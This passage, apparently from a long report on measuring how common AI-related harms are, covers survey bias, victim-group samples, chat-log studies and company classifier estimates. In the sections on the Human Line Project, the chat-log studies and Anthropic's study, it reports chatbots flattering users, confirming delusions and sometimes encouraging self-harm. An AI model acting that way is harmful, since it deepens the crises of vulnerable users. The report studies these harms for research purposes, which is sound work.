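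The method did well on the 2021 vaccination surveys. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (Andridge, 2023) applied it to the Facebook and Household Pulse data using only demographic variables. The ranges contained the official figure in every wave, and the method always identified the direction of the error. The estimate at $\phi = 0.5$ was close to the truth throughout for the Facebook survey, but too low in the early waves for the Household Pulse. Andridge did this analysis after the true figures were known, but used only data available at the time.

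Vaccination was a favourable case because age and education predicted it moderately well. When Andridge estimated vaccine hesitancy from the same surveys, the predictors were weaker and the ranges were 30 to 40 points wide on average.

Hammon and Zinn (2025), in *Validating an Index of Selection Bias for Proportions in Non-Probability Samples*, were the first outside the original group to test the index on proportions from a real self-selected sample. For an initial test on an artificial sample, they treated 10,963 respondents to a German random survey as the population and selected only the internet users with a strong interest in politics. The index's range contained the true bias for eight of ten characteristics but missed it for being Catholic and having children. On both, the selected group's average score was almost the same as everyone else's, so the index indicated little bias. In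 an earlier illustration with smartphone users, from *Assessing Non-Ignorable Selection Bias in Pre-Election Polling Estimates* (2022), the range contained 10 of 16 estimated biases.

Hammon and Zinn then examined data from a German company that recruits respondents through questions embedded in online articles. Respondents to one question were 66 years old on average, compared with 52 for the population, and 72% were men. Standard demographic variables had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the political opinions the company asked about, while the method's developers recommend at least 0.3 or 0.4. Adding variables for worries about immigration and personal finances helped, but the ranges were still very wide.

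Surveys of AI harm would probably face the same difficulty, since they also lack strong predictors. The index also assumes that the answers are true.

### Does the whole range fall on one side of the threshold?

A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Many policies are worthwhile only if the harm is common enough, and the threshold follows from the costs and benefits:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{annual cost}}{\text{population} \times \text{average loss per victim} \times \text{share of harm prevented}}$$

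Suppose a proposed rule would prevent a tenth of the losses from cloned-voice scams, and victims lose an average of $1,000 a year. In a country of 260 million adults, the rule would prevent $260 million in losses a year for every percentage point of prevalence. An opt-in survey finds that 6% of adults were victims. Officials think victims could be anywhere from half as likely to five times as likely as non-victims to take part (a participation ratio of 0.5 to 5), so the true figure lies between 1.3% and 11.3%.

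| Annual cost of the rule | Threshold prevalence | Participation ratio at which the rule breaks even | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $260 million | 1% | 6.3 | Worthwhile across the whole range |
| $780 million | 3% | 2.1 | Depends on the true ratio |
| $3.9 billion | 15% | 0.36 | Not worthwhile anywhere in the range |

Officials can decide on the cheapest and the most expensive rules without knowing the prevalence. The break-even ratio for the cheapest rule is 6.3, so someone who opposes it because the survey was opt-in would have to argue that victims were more than 6.3 times as likely as other people to take part.

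However, the range has to include every serious source of error. If the survey question has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the 6% falls to 1.2% before any adjustment for participation. The cheapest rule then breaks even at a ratio of about 1.2, and the case for it is no longer clear. In this case, adding trap questions to the survey would help officials more than better weighting.

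For the rule that costs $780 million, officials could compare the cost of each mistake. If they adopt it and the true prevalence is 1.3%, the country loses about $450 million a year. If they reject it and the true prevalence is 11.3%, the country forgoes about $2.2 billion a year. That favours adopting the rule, although much of the difference depends on whether a participation ratio as low as 0.5 is plausible. At a ratio of 1, the forgone benefit falls to $780 million.

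They could also pay for a random survey. If 1,000 random respondents answered truthfully and 2% were victims, the interval of 1.1% to 2.9% would fall just below the 3% threshold, and the officials could reject the rule. If 2.5% were victims, the interval would be 1.5% to 3.5%, and the officials would need about 3,700 respondents to lower its upper end to 3%.

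## Samples recruited by advocacy and victims' groups

Trying several participation ratios helps only if someone can name the highest plausible one, and nobody can do that for samples that campaigns and victims' groups recruit. These groups look for people who have suffered the harm, and everyone else has little reason to reply. The Stanford research project SPIRALS asks on its recruitment page, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" People who haven't had one probably won't respond.

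Suppose 95% of the people who answer such a call report the harm. The participation-ratio formula gives a true prevalence of 1.9% if affected people were 1,000 times as likely to answer as others, and 0.02% if they were 100,000 times as likely. Both ratios are believable for a call addressed to victims.

### Who reaches a helpline or a support group

Some victims are also more likely than others to appear in such a sample. A victim has to see the experience as a harm, learn that the group exists and be willing to talk. *Online Harassment, Digital Abuse, and Cyberstalking in America* (Lenhart, Ybarra and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2016 telephone survey of American internet users in which only 6% of people who had suffered online harassment had got help from a domestic violence centre, hotline or website. Among those aged 30 and over, 11% of harassed women had got such help, compared with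 below 1% of harassed men. If half the victims in that age group were men, women would still make up more than nine in ten people of that age in the services' records.

Campaign surveys that spread through shared links have a similar problem. Thorn's *Sextortion* (2019) describes a survey about threats to publish someone's sexual images, in which 91% of respondents were female. Thorn thought this might result from recruiting online without targeting particular groups. Boys may have rarely been threatened or rarely answered the survey.

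The *AI Chatbots Survey* by Global Action Plan, a British campaign group, asks adults about their own experiences or those of a young person they care for. Respondents must give a name and email address, partly to show that they are real people. This should discourage invented stories, but it may put off victims who want to stay anonymous.

### Two surveys of intimate images

Before deepfakes were common, two American surveys asked about sexual images shared without the subject's consent. *Nonconsensual Image Sharing* (Lenhart, Ybarra and Price-Feeney, 2016) reports the telephone survey above, which Data & Society, a research institute in New York, ran. *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration* (Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba, 2017) reports a survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), which campaigns against this kind of abuse and recruited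 respondents through Facebook advertisements.

| | Data & Society | CCRI |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | May–July 2016 | November 2016–March 2017 |
| Recruitment | Calls to landlines and mobiles | Facebook advertisements, with quotas by state and sex |
| Respondents | 3,002 internet users aged 15 and over | 3,044 adults |
| How they answered | To an interviewer | Anonymous online form |
| What counted | Posting nude or nearly nude images online to harm or embarrass the person | Sharing a sexually explicit image by any route, for any reason |
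| Images shared | 2% | 8% |
| Threats only | About 2% | 4.8% |
| Either | 4% | 12.8% |

The difference in wording could explain the whole gap in the first result. CCRI also asked respondents whether they had shared such images of others. Of the 159 who said yes, 12% said they were upset with the person or wanted to cause harm, while 79% said they were just sharing with friends. At most 30% had used social media or a website, and the most common route was a text message. If the victims' images were shared by the same routes, a question about online posting would have captured at most 30% of CCRI's 8%, or 2.4%, which is close to Data & Society's 2%. This check is rough because people who share images may play down their motives, and victims are more likely to discover a public post than a private text.

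The figures for threats suggest that recruitment mattered too. A threat is nearly always meant to harm or embarrass, so Data & Society's requirement of that intent should have excluded few cases, yet CCRI's figure is more than twice as high. If recruitment alone explained this, people who had been threatened would have been about 2.5 times as likely as others to take part in the CCRI survey. Adjusting for the same ratio would lower CCRI's 8% for shared images to 3.4%. But Data & Society's figures are rounded, its question covered only threats to post online, and people may disclose more on an anonymous form than to an interviewer.

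The two checks point to different causes, and the published data aren't enough to determine how much each contributed, because the study changed the question and the recruitment at the same time. Asking a random sample CCRI's question would have separated the two effects. Eaton and colleagues had a good reason to change the wording, since a person whose photograph circulates among strangers is a victim whatever the sender intended.

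CCRI's advertisements did not call for victims but invited people to say what they thought about "sharing nude images online", with pictures of envelopes and raised hands. They offered no payment, which removed a common motive for false answers. The sample was still unrepresentative. It was 82% White and 1.3% African American, 39% were in college, and 24% were gay, lesbian or bisexual, a group that reported higher rates of abuse. If this group were 5% of adults and twice as likely as others to be victims, correcting their share would lower the estimated victimization rate from 8% to 6.8%. The excess of students probably mattered less, since the rate among people aged 18 to 25 was only slightly higher, at 8.8%.

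Eaton and colleagues wrote that generalising beyond their sample would be "inappropriate". *Nonconsensual porn is a growing threat among young adults, researchers find* (Adkins, 2019), a university press release, kept part of this caution by reporting the result as one in 12 "respondents in a nationwide survey". The campaign site Fight the New Drug turned this into "1 in 12 U.S. adults".

The other figure was also overstated, even though it came from a random sample. Lenhart and colleagues wrote in their subtitle that one in 25 Americans "has been a victim of 'revenge porn'", although half of that 4% had only received threats. Business Insider converted the percentage into people in its headline, *Nearly 10 million Americans are victims of revenge porn, study finds*. The number would be about five million if it included only people whose images someone had posted.

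### The Human Line Project

The Human Line Project is a Canadian support group for people whose lives chatbots have upended, often through delusions. Etienne Brisson, a business coach, helped start it in 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was involuntarily hospitalised for three weeks. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and messaged about 25 people in the first week. About ten replied, and six of their accounts involved a death or hospitalisation.

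Press coverage then brought in more members. One man joined after reading a *New York Times* article about Allan Brooks, another early member, and recognising his own experience in it. The group has about 200 members, including friends and relatives of affected people, and its moderators put journalists and researchers in touch with members willing to talk. News stories therefore tend to attract people whose experiences resemble those described, and these people may become the subjects of later stories.

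The group's numbers are easy to overinterpret. Stephen (2026) quotes a *Guardian* article saying that the project "has collected stories from 22 countries". This shows how widely the project is known, but not how common the harm is in any of those countries.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people sent through the project's web form between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 127 came from North America and one from Africa. Clinicians coded 102 of the reports as describing delusions. Hospital admissions appeared in 39 and suicides in four. Nobody verified the accounts, and Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" that suggests neither prevalence nor causation. Brisson is a co-author, and two other co-authors have research funding from OpenAI for unrelated work.

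Even the percentages within this sample depend on who filled in the form. Relatives, partners and friends sent 90 of the reports, and 84% of these mentioned isolation, compared with 31% of the first-hand reports. A psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of first-hand reports and 9% of the others, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnoses. The combined figure of 32% is therefore too low, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that two-thirds of these people had no psychiatric history.

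Where reports gave a starting date, it was usually between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues suggest that this may reflect growing use of chatbots, and also point to an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Another possible explanation is that the form opened in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report a recent crisis than an old one.

### What the members' chat logs show

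*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses complete conversations from 19 people, many of them obtained through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages, which a language model sorted using 28 categories. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, judged the study's size by the number of messages, but the sample size for any statement about people is 19. A pattern that appeared in none of the 19 logs could still occur in up to about 15% of similar cases.

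All 19 users showed delusional thinking because Moore and colleagues excluded logs without it. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were flattering or overly agreeable, but without a comparison group of ordinary users, the study can't show whether that share is lower in conversations that end well.

The logs are much better evidence of what happened in these conversations. Two researchers checked by hand the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

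*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used 19 users' chat logs to test whether chatbots fed the users' delusions or merely echoed them. A statistical model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted much better than one that left it out. When a chatbot endorsed a delusion, the user was more likely to do so in later messages, even after the model accounted for what the user had already written. The chatbot's influence on the user faded more slowly than the user's influence on the chatbot.

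This is evidence that the chatbots did more than mirror these users, but it does not prove causation, since something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could have driven a user's later messages. Mehta and colleagues limit their findings to people who had severe episodes and chose to submit their logs, and they say their method is unsuitable for screening a population. When checked against human judgement, about a third of the user messages that their classifier flagged as delusional were false alarms, even though these users had many real delusions.

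### What such accounts can establish

A few well-documented cases are enough to show that a harm exists. Journalists had investigated the events behind some of Moore and colleagues' logs, and the reporting matched the conversations. Victims' accounts also show how severe a harm can become, although the typical case is probably milder than those that reach a support group.

These samples also show where help fails. Brisson found few resources for families in 2025. Many of Moore and colleagues' participants had repeated crises while chatting, so the researchers doubted that giving out hotline numbers is enough for everyone. A safeguard that repeatedly fails even one person is worth fixing, however rare the problem.

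The accounts are also useful for designing a population survey. Almost half of the delusions in the Human Line reports involved a belief that the AI was conscious, so a survey could ask about that belief directly instead of using the word "delusion". It should also question relatives, because someone who has lost insight will not report a delusion. Relatives and other observers described a loss of insight in 60% of their reports, compared with 22% of first-hand reports. The survey should ask everyone the same questions about psychiatric history and the date the trouble began.

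Other sources include different victims. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Only 30% of the Human Line reports mention that the person saw a health professional, so many of those cases are probably missing from hospital records. When two incomplete lists partly overlap, the size of the overlap can help estimate how many people are on neither.

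### Capture–recapture

Ecologists developed this method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For people, the two catches are lists. Suppose a helpline in one city has a list of 200 victims of sexual deepfakes, the police have a list of 150, and 30 names appear on both. The helpline therefore knows 30 of the 150 victims on the police list, or 20%. If it also knows 20% of all victims, its 200 names imply a total of 1,000:

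$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{30} = 1{,}000$$

The two lists contain 320 different people, so if the estimated total is about 1,000 victims, about 680 are on neither list. In a city of 500,000 adults, the prevalence would be 0.2%. Because the estimate of the total depends on only 30 names that appear on both lists, its 95% interval is roughly 700 to 1,260.

That interval assumes that being on one list doesn't change a victim's chance of being on the other, that staff match the names correctly, and that the group of victims stays the same while the lists are growing. Everyone on the lists must also be a real victim. Breaking these assumptions can move the estimate much further than chance:

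| Situation | Shared names found | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 30 | 1,000 |
| The helpline sends many callers to the police | 60 | 500 |
| The helpline and the police attract different victims | 15 | 2,000 |
| Staff miss a third of the matches | 20 | 1,500 |

With a third list, analysts can check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others and adjust for it, but they cannot count victims who would never contact anyone, however many lists they use.

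Privacy is another obstacle. The Human Line Project rightly removed identifying details before passing its reports to Morrin and colleagues, so the researchers could not have matched the reports to hospital records. To allow matching, the project and a hospital would have to let a trusted third party compare coded identifiers.

### Respondent-driven sampling

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling in 1997 to study people who inject drugs. Researchers start with a few members of the hidden group and give each a small number of coupons, often three, to pass on to other members. The new recruits get coupons as well, and after several rounds the sample should depend little on who was recruited first.

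People who know many other members are likelier to receive a coupon, so researchers ask each recruit how many members they know and give the well-connected less weight. Suppose 50 recruits have been in hospital and know 20 other members each, while 50 have not and know five each. The raw share who have been in hospital is 50%. Weighting each person by one divided by the number of members they know gives:

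$$\frac{50/20}{50/20 + 50/5} = \frac{2.5}{12.5} = 20\%$$

Respondent-driven sampling assumes that members know one another, that their contacts form one connected network, and that they pass on coupons roughly at random. It mainly estimates the make-up of the group, so estimating prevalence also requires a separate estimate of the group's size.

Respondent-driven sampling, in which participants recruit people they know by passing on coupons, requires members of the population to know one another, and victims of AI harms often don't. Two people with chatbot delusions in different towns would normally have met only through a support group, so the coupons would circulate among people already in contact with the group. The method might work in a school where boys had made fake nudes of dozens of girls, because the victims would probably know one another.

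### The network scale-up method

H. Russell Bernard and other anthropologists devised this method after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, when they wanted to estimate the number of deaths. Researchers ask ordinary people, ideally a random sample, how many people they know who belong to the hidden group. They also estimate how many people each respondent knows altogether, using groups of known size. For example, if 1% of adults are nurses and a respondent knows three, that person probably knows about 300 adults. The estimate is:

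$$\text{size of hidden group} = \frac{\text{affected people whom respondents know}}{\text{all people whom respondents know}} \times \text{population}$$

If 1,000 respondents know 300 adults each and report 600 affected acquaintances, an estimated 0.2% of adults are affected (600 out of 300,000). In a country of 260 million adults, that is 520,000 people. Asking the same 1,000 respondents about themselves would find about two victims. McAfee and Thorn asked only whether respondents knew a victim, not how many they knew, so their surveys can't be used this way.

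The estimate is right only if people know what has happened to their acquaintances and if victims have as many acquaintances as other people. Victims of sexual deepfakes often keep quiet. If respondents knew about only one case in four, the true number in the example would be about 2.1 million.

None of the three methods appears to have produced a published estimate of an AI harm. Capture–recapture would probably suit cloned-voice fraud best, because victims who lose money often report it to a bank or the police, and both record their names. Network scale-up looks more promising for chatbot delusions, because relatives may notice them before the person affected does. The main danger with network scale-up would be mistaken reports. If respondents wrongly described one in 500 of their acquaintances as deluded, a true rate of 0.2% would appear as 0.4%.

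## Estimates drawn from AI companies' own user data

Unlike a support group, an AI company can count all its users, but it has to infer from their messages which of them are affected. It defines the behaviour it wants to count, such as signs of mania, and uses a language model to flag conversations that fit. People check some of the results by hand. The company then divides the number of flagged users, conversations or messages by the total.

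Estimates from a company's own user data can draw on millions of conversations, but they cover only one product. When the behaviour is rare, most of the cases a classifier flags can be false positives even if the classifier is highly accurate.

### Users, conversations or messages

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in a week and send 20,000 messages in 5,000 conversations. One person is in a mental health crisis and mentions it in five messages across two conversations.

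| Denominator | Affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Conversations | 2 of 5,000 | 0.04% |
| Messages | 5 of 20,000 | 0.025% |

All three shares are correct, and a company that wanted the problem to look small could publish the last one. Only the share of users is a prevalence, because only it is meant to describe people. In practice it is usually calculated from accounts, so someone with two accounts is counted twice and a family that shares one is counted once.

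### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

The best-known estimates from an AI company's own user data come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a blog post about changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, if 800 million use ChatGPT weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
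| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The two suicide figures measure different things. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. It did not publish the classifier's sensitivity or specificity or the number of conversations it analysed, or say whether it had corrected the shares for the classifier's mistakes. It warned that "even small differences" in measurement can change the results significantly. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project, and OpenAI reports that they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable.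 This figure does not measure agreement on whether users were ill.

Journalists produced the last column of the table by multiplying the shares of users that OpenAI reported by a user count that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given separately. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* does this and repeats OpenAI's warnings that the estimates are rough and the categories overlap. Because of the overlap, the number of people showing at least one sign could be from 1.2 million to about 3 million.

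Other reports introduced errors. To Vima's *Over a million ChatGPT users report suicidal thoughts* printed 0.07% as 0.7%, next to a figure of 600,000 people that fits only 0.07%. *ChatGPT shares data on how many users exhibit psychosis or suicidal thoughts* included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although OpenAI had counted them separately and found twice as many users. The *Guardian*'s *More than a million people every week show suicidal intent* got the number right, but its subheading presented the finding as being about how AI can worsen mental health, when OpenAI had estimated only how many users showed signs of distress, whatever the cause.

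OpenAI published only the weekly share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, which is 0.07%. The yearly share would be the same if the same people showed signs every week, but 52 times as high, or about 3.6%, if they were different people every week. A company could measure the yearly share by following accounts over time.

### Why most flagged cases can be false

Suppose that 0.07% of users are in a crisis, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, 700 are in a crisis, and the classifier flags 560 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300, or about 1,000 people. In total it flags about 1,560 users, or 0.156%, and 36% of them are in a crisis. If a company with 800 million users treated everyone flagged as being in a crisis, it would report about 1.25 million people when the true number was 560,000.

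OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing it to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The company doesn't say whether 0.07% is the share its classifier flagged or a corrected estimate. The table uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, assuming a sensitivity of 80%, to show what the true share would be if 0.07% were the flagged share.

| Specificity | True share behind a flagged 0.07% | People, of 800 million |
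|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 100% | 0.088% | 700,000 |

A difference of 0.04 percentage points in specificity, from 99.95% to 99.99%, triples the estimate.

The share of messages flagged is some evidence that the flags aren't just random mistakes. If the average user sends 28 messages a week, 0.01% of messages works out at four flagged messages for each flagged user. Random mistakes would be spread more widely, with roughly one flagged message each for about 0.28% of users. The flagged messages are concentrated among fewer people, as they would be in real crises. This assumes that OpenAI counts a user after one flagged message, which the post doesn't specify. Some systematic mistakes would also produce clusters, for example if a novelist spent a week writing dialogue for a paranoid character.

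Reading a random sample of flagged conversations would remove much of this uncertainty. If reviewers read 400 and judged 144 to be real, they could estimate that about 36% of flagged cases were real, give or take five points. Finding the cases the classifier missed is much harder. In the example, only one unflagged user in about 7,100 is in a crisis, so reviewers would first need a looser classifier to pick out borderline cases. This review takes staff, and the few people at OpenAI who read ChatGPT messages can't keep up with the disturbing ones, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

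### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has published much more about its method. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. They sampled 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from one week of December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated each kind of risk in the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe.

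The most common severe risk was to the user's beliefs, and it appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In these cases, the chatbot typically confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, for instance by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it.

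Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, while OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, so Anthropic's rate of 0.076% does not confirm OpenAI's rate of 0.07%.

The share of conversations that carry a risk depends on what else people use the product for. Software development made up about 40% of the sample, and under 1% of those conversations had a moderate or severe risk, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If programmers doubled their use and all the severe cases were in other conversations, the severe rate would fall from 0.076% to 0.054% even though the number of severe cases stayed the same.

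#### How well the classifier was checked

To check the larger model, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. The model matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure includes cases where the model called a conversation severe and the person called it moderate, and the estimated rate of severe cases depends on that distinction.

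Sharma and colleagues also chose many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, to have enough to check. This is a sensible way to test whether the model recognises severe cases, but it can't show how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary traffic, where more than 99.9% of conversations are not severe. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Even if a reviewer found no false alarms in 350 ordinary conversations, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9%.

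The margins of error don't reflect any of this. For the 0.048%, the 95% interval runs only from 0.045% to 0.052%.

Some mistakes are visible in the results. For example, one scale was meant to find users who treat the AI as an authority, but it also picked up users who made the AI call *them* "Master". When Sharma and colleagues sorted the flagged conversations by the role the AI played, conversations of this kind were the second largest of five groups.

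Other mistakes lower the estimates. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small model wrongly discarded about 12% of those rated moderate or severe. The larger model also assessed each conversation separately, so it missed anyone who came to regret the chatbot's advice a week later. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their rates of actual harm a probable lower bound. That would be right if false alarms were rare, but the researchers had checked those classifiers on only a handful of real examples.

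"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" applies Claude's rate to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and estimates that about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs. The researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies, because their models behave differently and attract different users. They published their classification prompts, so another company could run the same test on its own conversations.

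### What company data leave out

An estimate for the whole population has to include people who don't use the product. If a third of adults used ChatGPT in a given week and 0.07% of them showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 0.023% of all adults. Company data may also miss people whom a chatbot has harmed, because someone who spent the week in a psychiatric ward, or had already deleted the app on a doctor's advice, is not an active user that week.

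Adding up several companies' figures would not solve this, because many people use more than one chatbot. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 76.5% of the 408 people who gave researchers their ChatGPT histories also used another AI service. A person who discussed the same delusion with ChatGPT and Claude would count twice in the total.

Company data can't replace surveys for cloned-voice scams and sexual deepfakes, because the victims aren't the companies' users. A voice-cloning company could count suspicious recordings made by its users, but not how many people heard them or lost money.

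Company data alone also can't show whether a chatbot caused a user's distress. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would experience psychosis in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or randomly assign people to different amounts or kinds of use. Comparing OpenAI's share with the general population's rate of psychosis would not be enough, because people who are already unwell may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, and many people with psychosis never mention their symptoms to one.

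Outside tests can show how a product behaves, but not how many people it affects. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media, which runs the institute, said that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Only OpenAI knows how many real teenagers have had such conversations and how many of their parents were alerted.

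### Public and donated chat logs

Researchers without access to a company's records can use conversations that people have agreed to share. The best-known public collection is WildChat, about a million conversations that Wenting Zhao and colleagues gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who let them record and publish the conversations. People who need a free chatbot and don't mind strangers reading their messages are not a representative sample of users, and someone in despair may well avoid such a service.

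Other researchers ask people to donate their chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), people recruited through Prolific used their right under EU data protection law to obtain a copy of their ChatGPT data and then donated it. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) paid workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, to export their complete histories, and describes them as a convenience sample. Donated histories show what one person did over months, which Anthropic's study could not, and researchers can also ask the donors questions.

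Donors select themselves into these samples by joining a panel, using a chatbot and agreeing to hand over their conversations. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) found that fewer than 5% of 500 Americans recruited on Prolific in September 2025 had never used a chatbot, compared with 66% of all Americans. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) accepted only people with at least 50 conversations, and notes that donors could have left some out. Donors might well leave out conversations about suicide, for example.

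The evidence on who agrees to donate their chat logs is mixed. In *AI-Assisted Submissions*, established ChatGPT users who donated used it about as often as those who didn't, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of users of the companion service Character.AI, the 237 donors were more often single than non-donors, had used the service for longer and confided in it more. Each additional point on the self-disclosure scale was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of donating. Self-disclosure matters more than frequency of use for estimating harm, because people who confide in a chatbot are the ones whose distress appears in the logs.

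*The Rise of AI Companions* used a Heckman selection model to correct for differences between people who donated their data and those who did not. The model estimates each person's chance of donating and adjusts the results accordingly. Like weighting, the correction depends on how well the measured characteristics explain who donates. The paper's text and table contradict each other on whether heavier users were more or less likely to donate.

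The way users are selected can affect an estimate more than any other factor. Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who all reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. The definitions differ, but most of the 1,500-fold gap surely comes from which users were sampled.

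### When company data are the best source

Company data are the best source for a rare behaviour that happens inside one product. If 0.07% of users show signs of a crisis in a week, a survey of 1,000 users would find, on average, fewer than one of them, even if everybody answered honestly. Company data are also good for measuring change, as long as the company keeps the same definition and classifier.

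The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate for this. In the example with a specificity of 99.9%, if the true share of users in crisis halves from 0.07% to 0.035%, the flagged share falls from 0.156% to 0.128%. The direction is right, but the flagged share falls by only 18% because the number of false alarms hardly changes. A company that knew its classifier's specificity could subtract the false alarms.

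Companies change their methods, and OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with its first ones. To track a trend across such a change, it would have to run the old and new classifiers side by side for a while or apply the new one to old conversations. The second option requires keeping those conversations, which reduces users' privacy.

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so to look back over a year, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The same classifier rated all the interactions, so a change of method can't explain the rise, but a change in who gives ratings could. For example, as models made fewer plain mistakes, people may have stopped sending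 complaints about bad code, leaving a larger share of emotional conversations. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift between topics can't be the whole explanation, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Trends in donated logs have a similar weakness, since *LLMs as Oracles* could not fully separate changes in users from changes in the models.

Newer company figures don't update the 2025 estimates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reports better responses on internal tests but gives no new estimate of the share of users in distress. In October, OpenAI said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that less than 2% chat for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).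 These figures measure use, not harm, and an average can hide the heavy users whom parents worry about. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 11 minutes, the average would still be just over 14 minutes.

OpenAI also said that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped or paused within five minutes, 凤凰网 reported. Many of them might have stopped anyway. OpenAI could test this by withholding the reminder from a random group of users for a few weeks, which only the company can do on this scale.

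Access rules could let outside researchers check companies' estimates. The EU's data protection law gives each user a right to their own records, so researchers who rely on it have to find willing donors one at a time. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and lets approved researchers request data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. With similar access to chatbot records, researchers could read random samples of flagged and borderline conversations in a secure facility and publish the classifier's error rates. They could also apply one definition to several companies' data and follow accounts long enough to turn weekly shares into yearly ones. If members of a randomly recruited survey panel let researchers link their answers to their chat records, researchers could also estimate how much distress people never disclose to the chatbot.

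## What incident databases and complaint counts can show

Incident databases and complaint systems can record harm from any AI system, including scams and fake images whose victims never used AI themselves. An AI company's records cover only its own products, but the company knows how many users it has. Incident and complaint totals have no such denominator, so a rise need not mean that AI has become more dangerous.

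### How an event becomes a record

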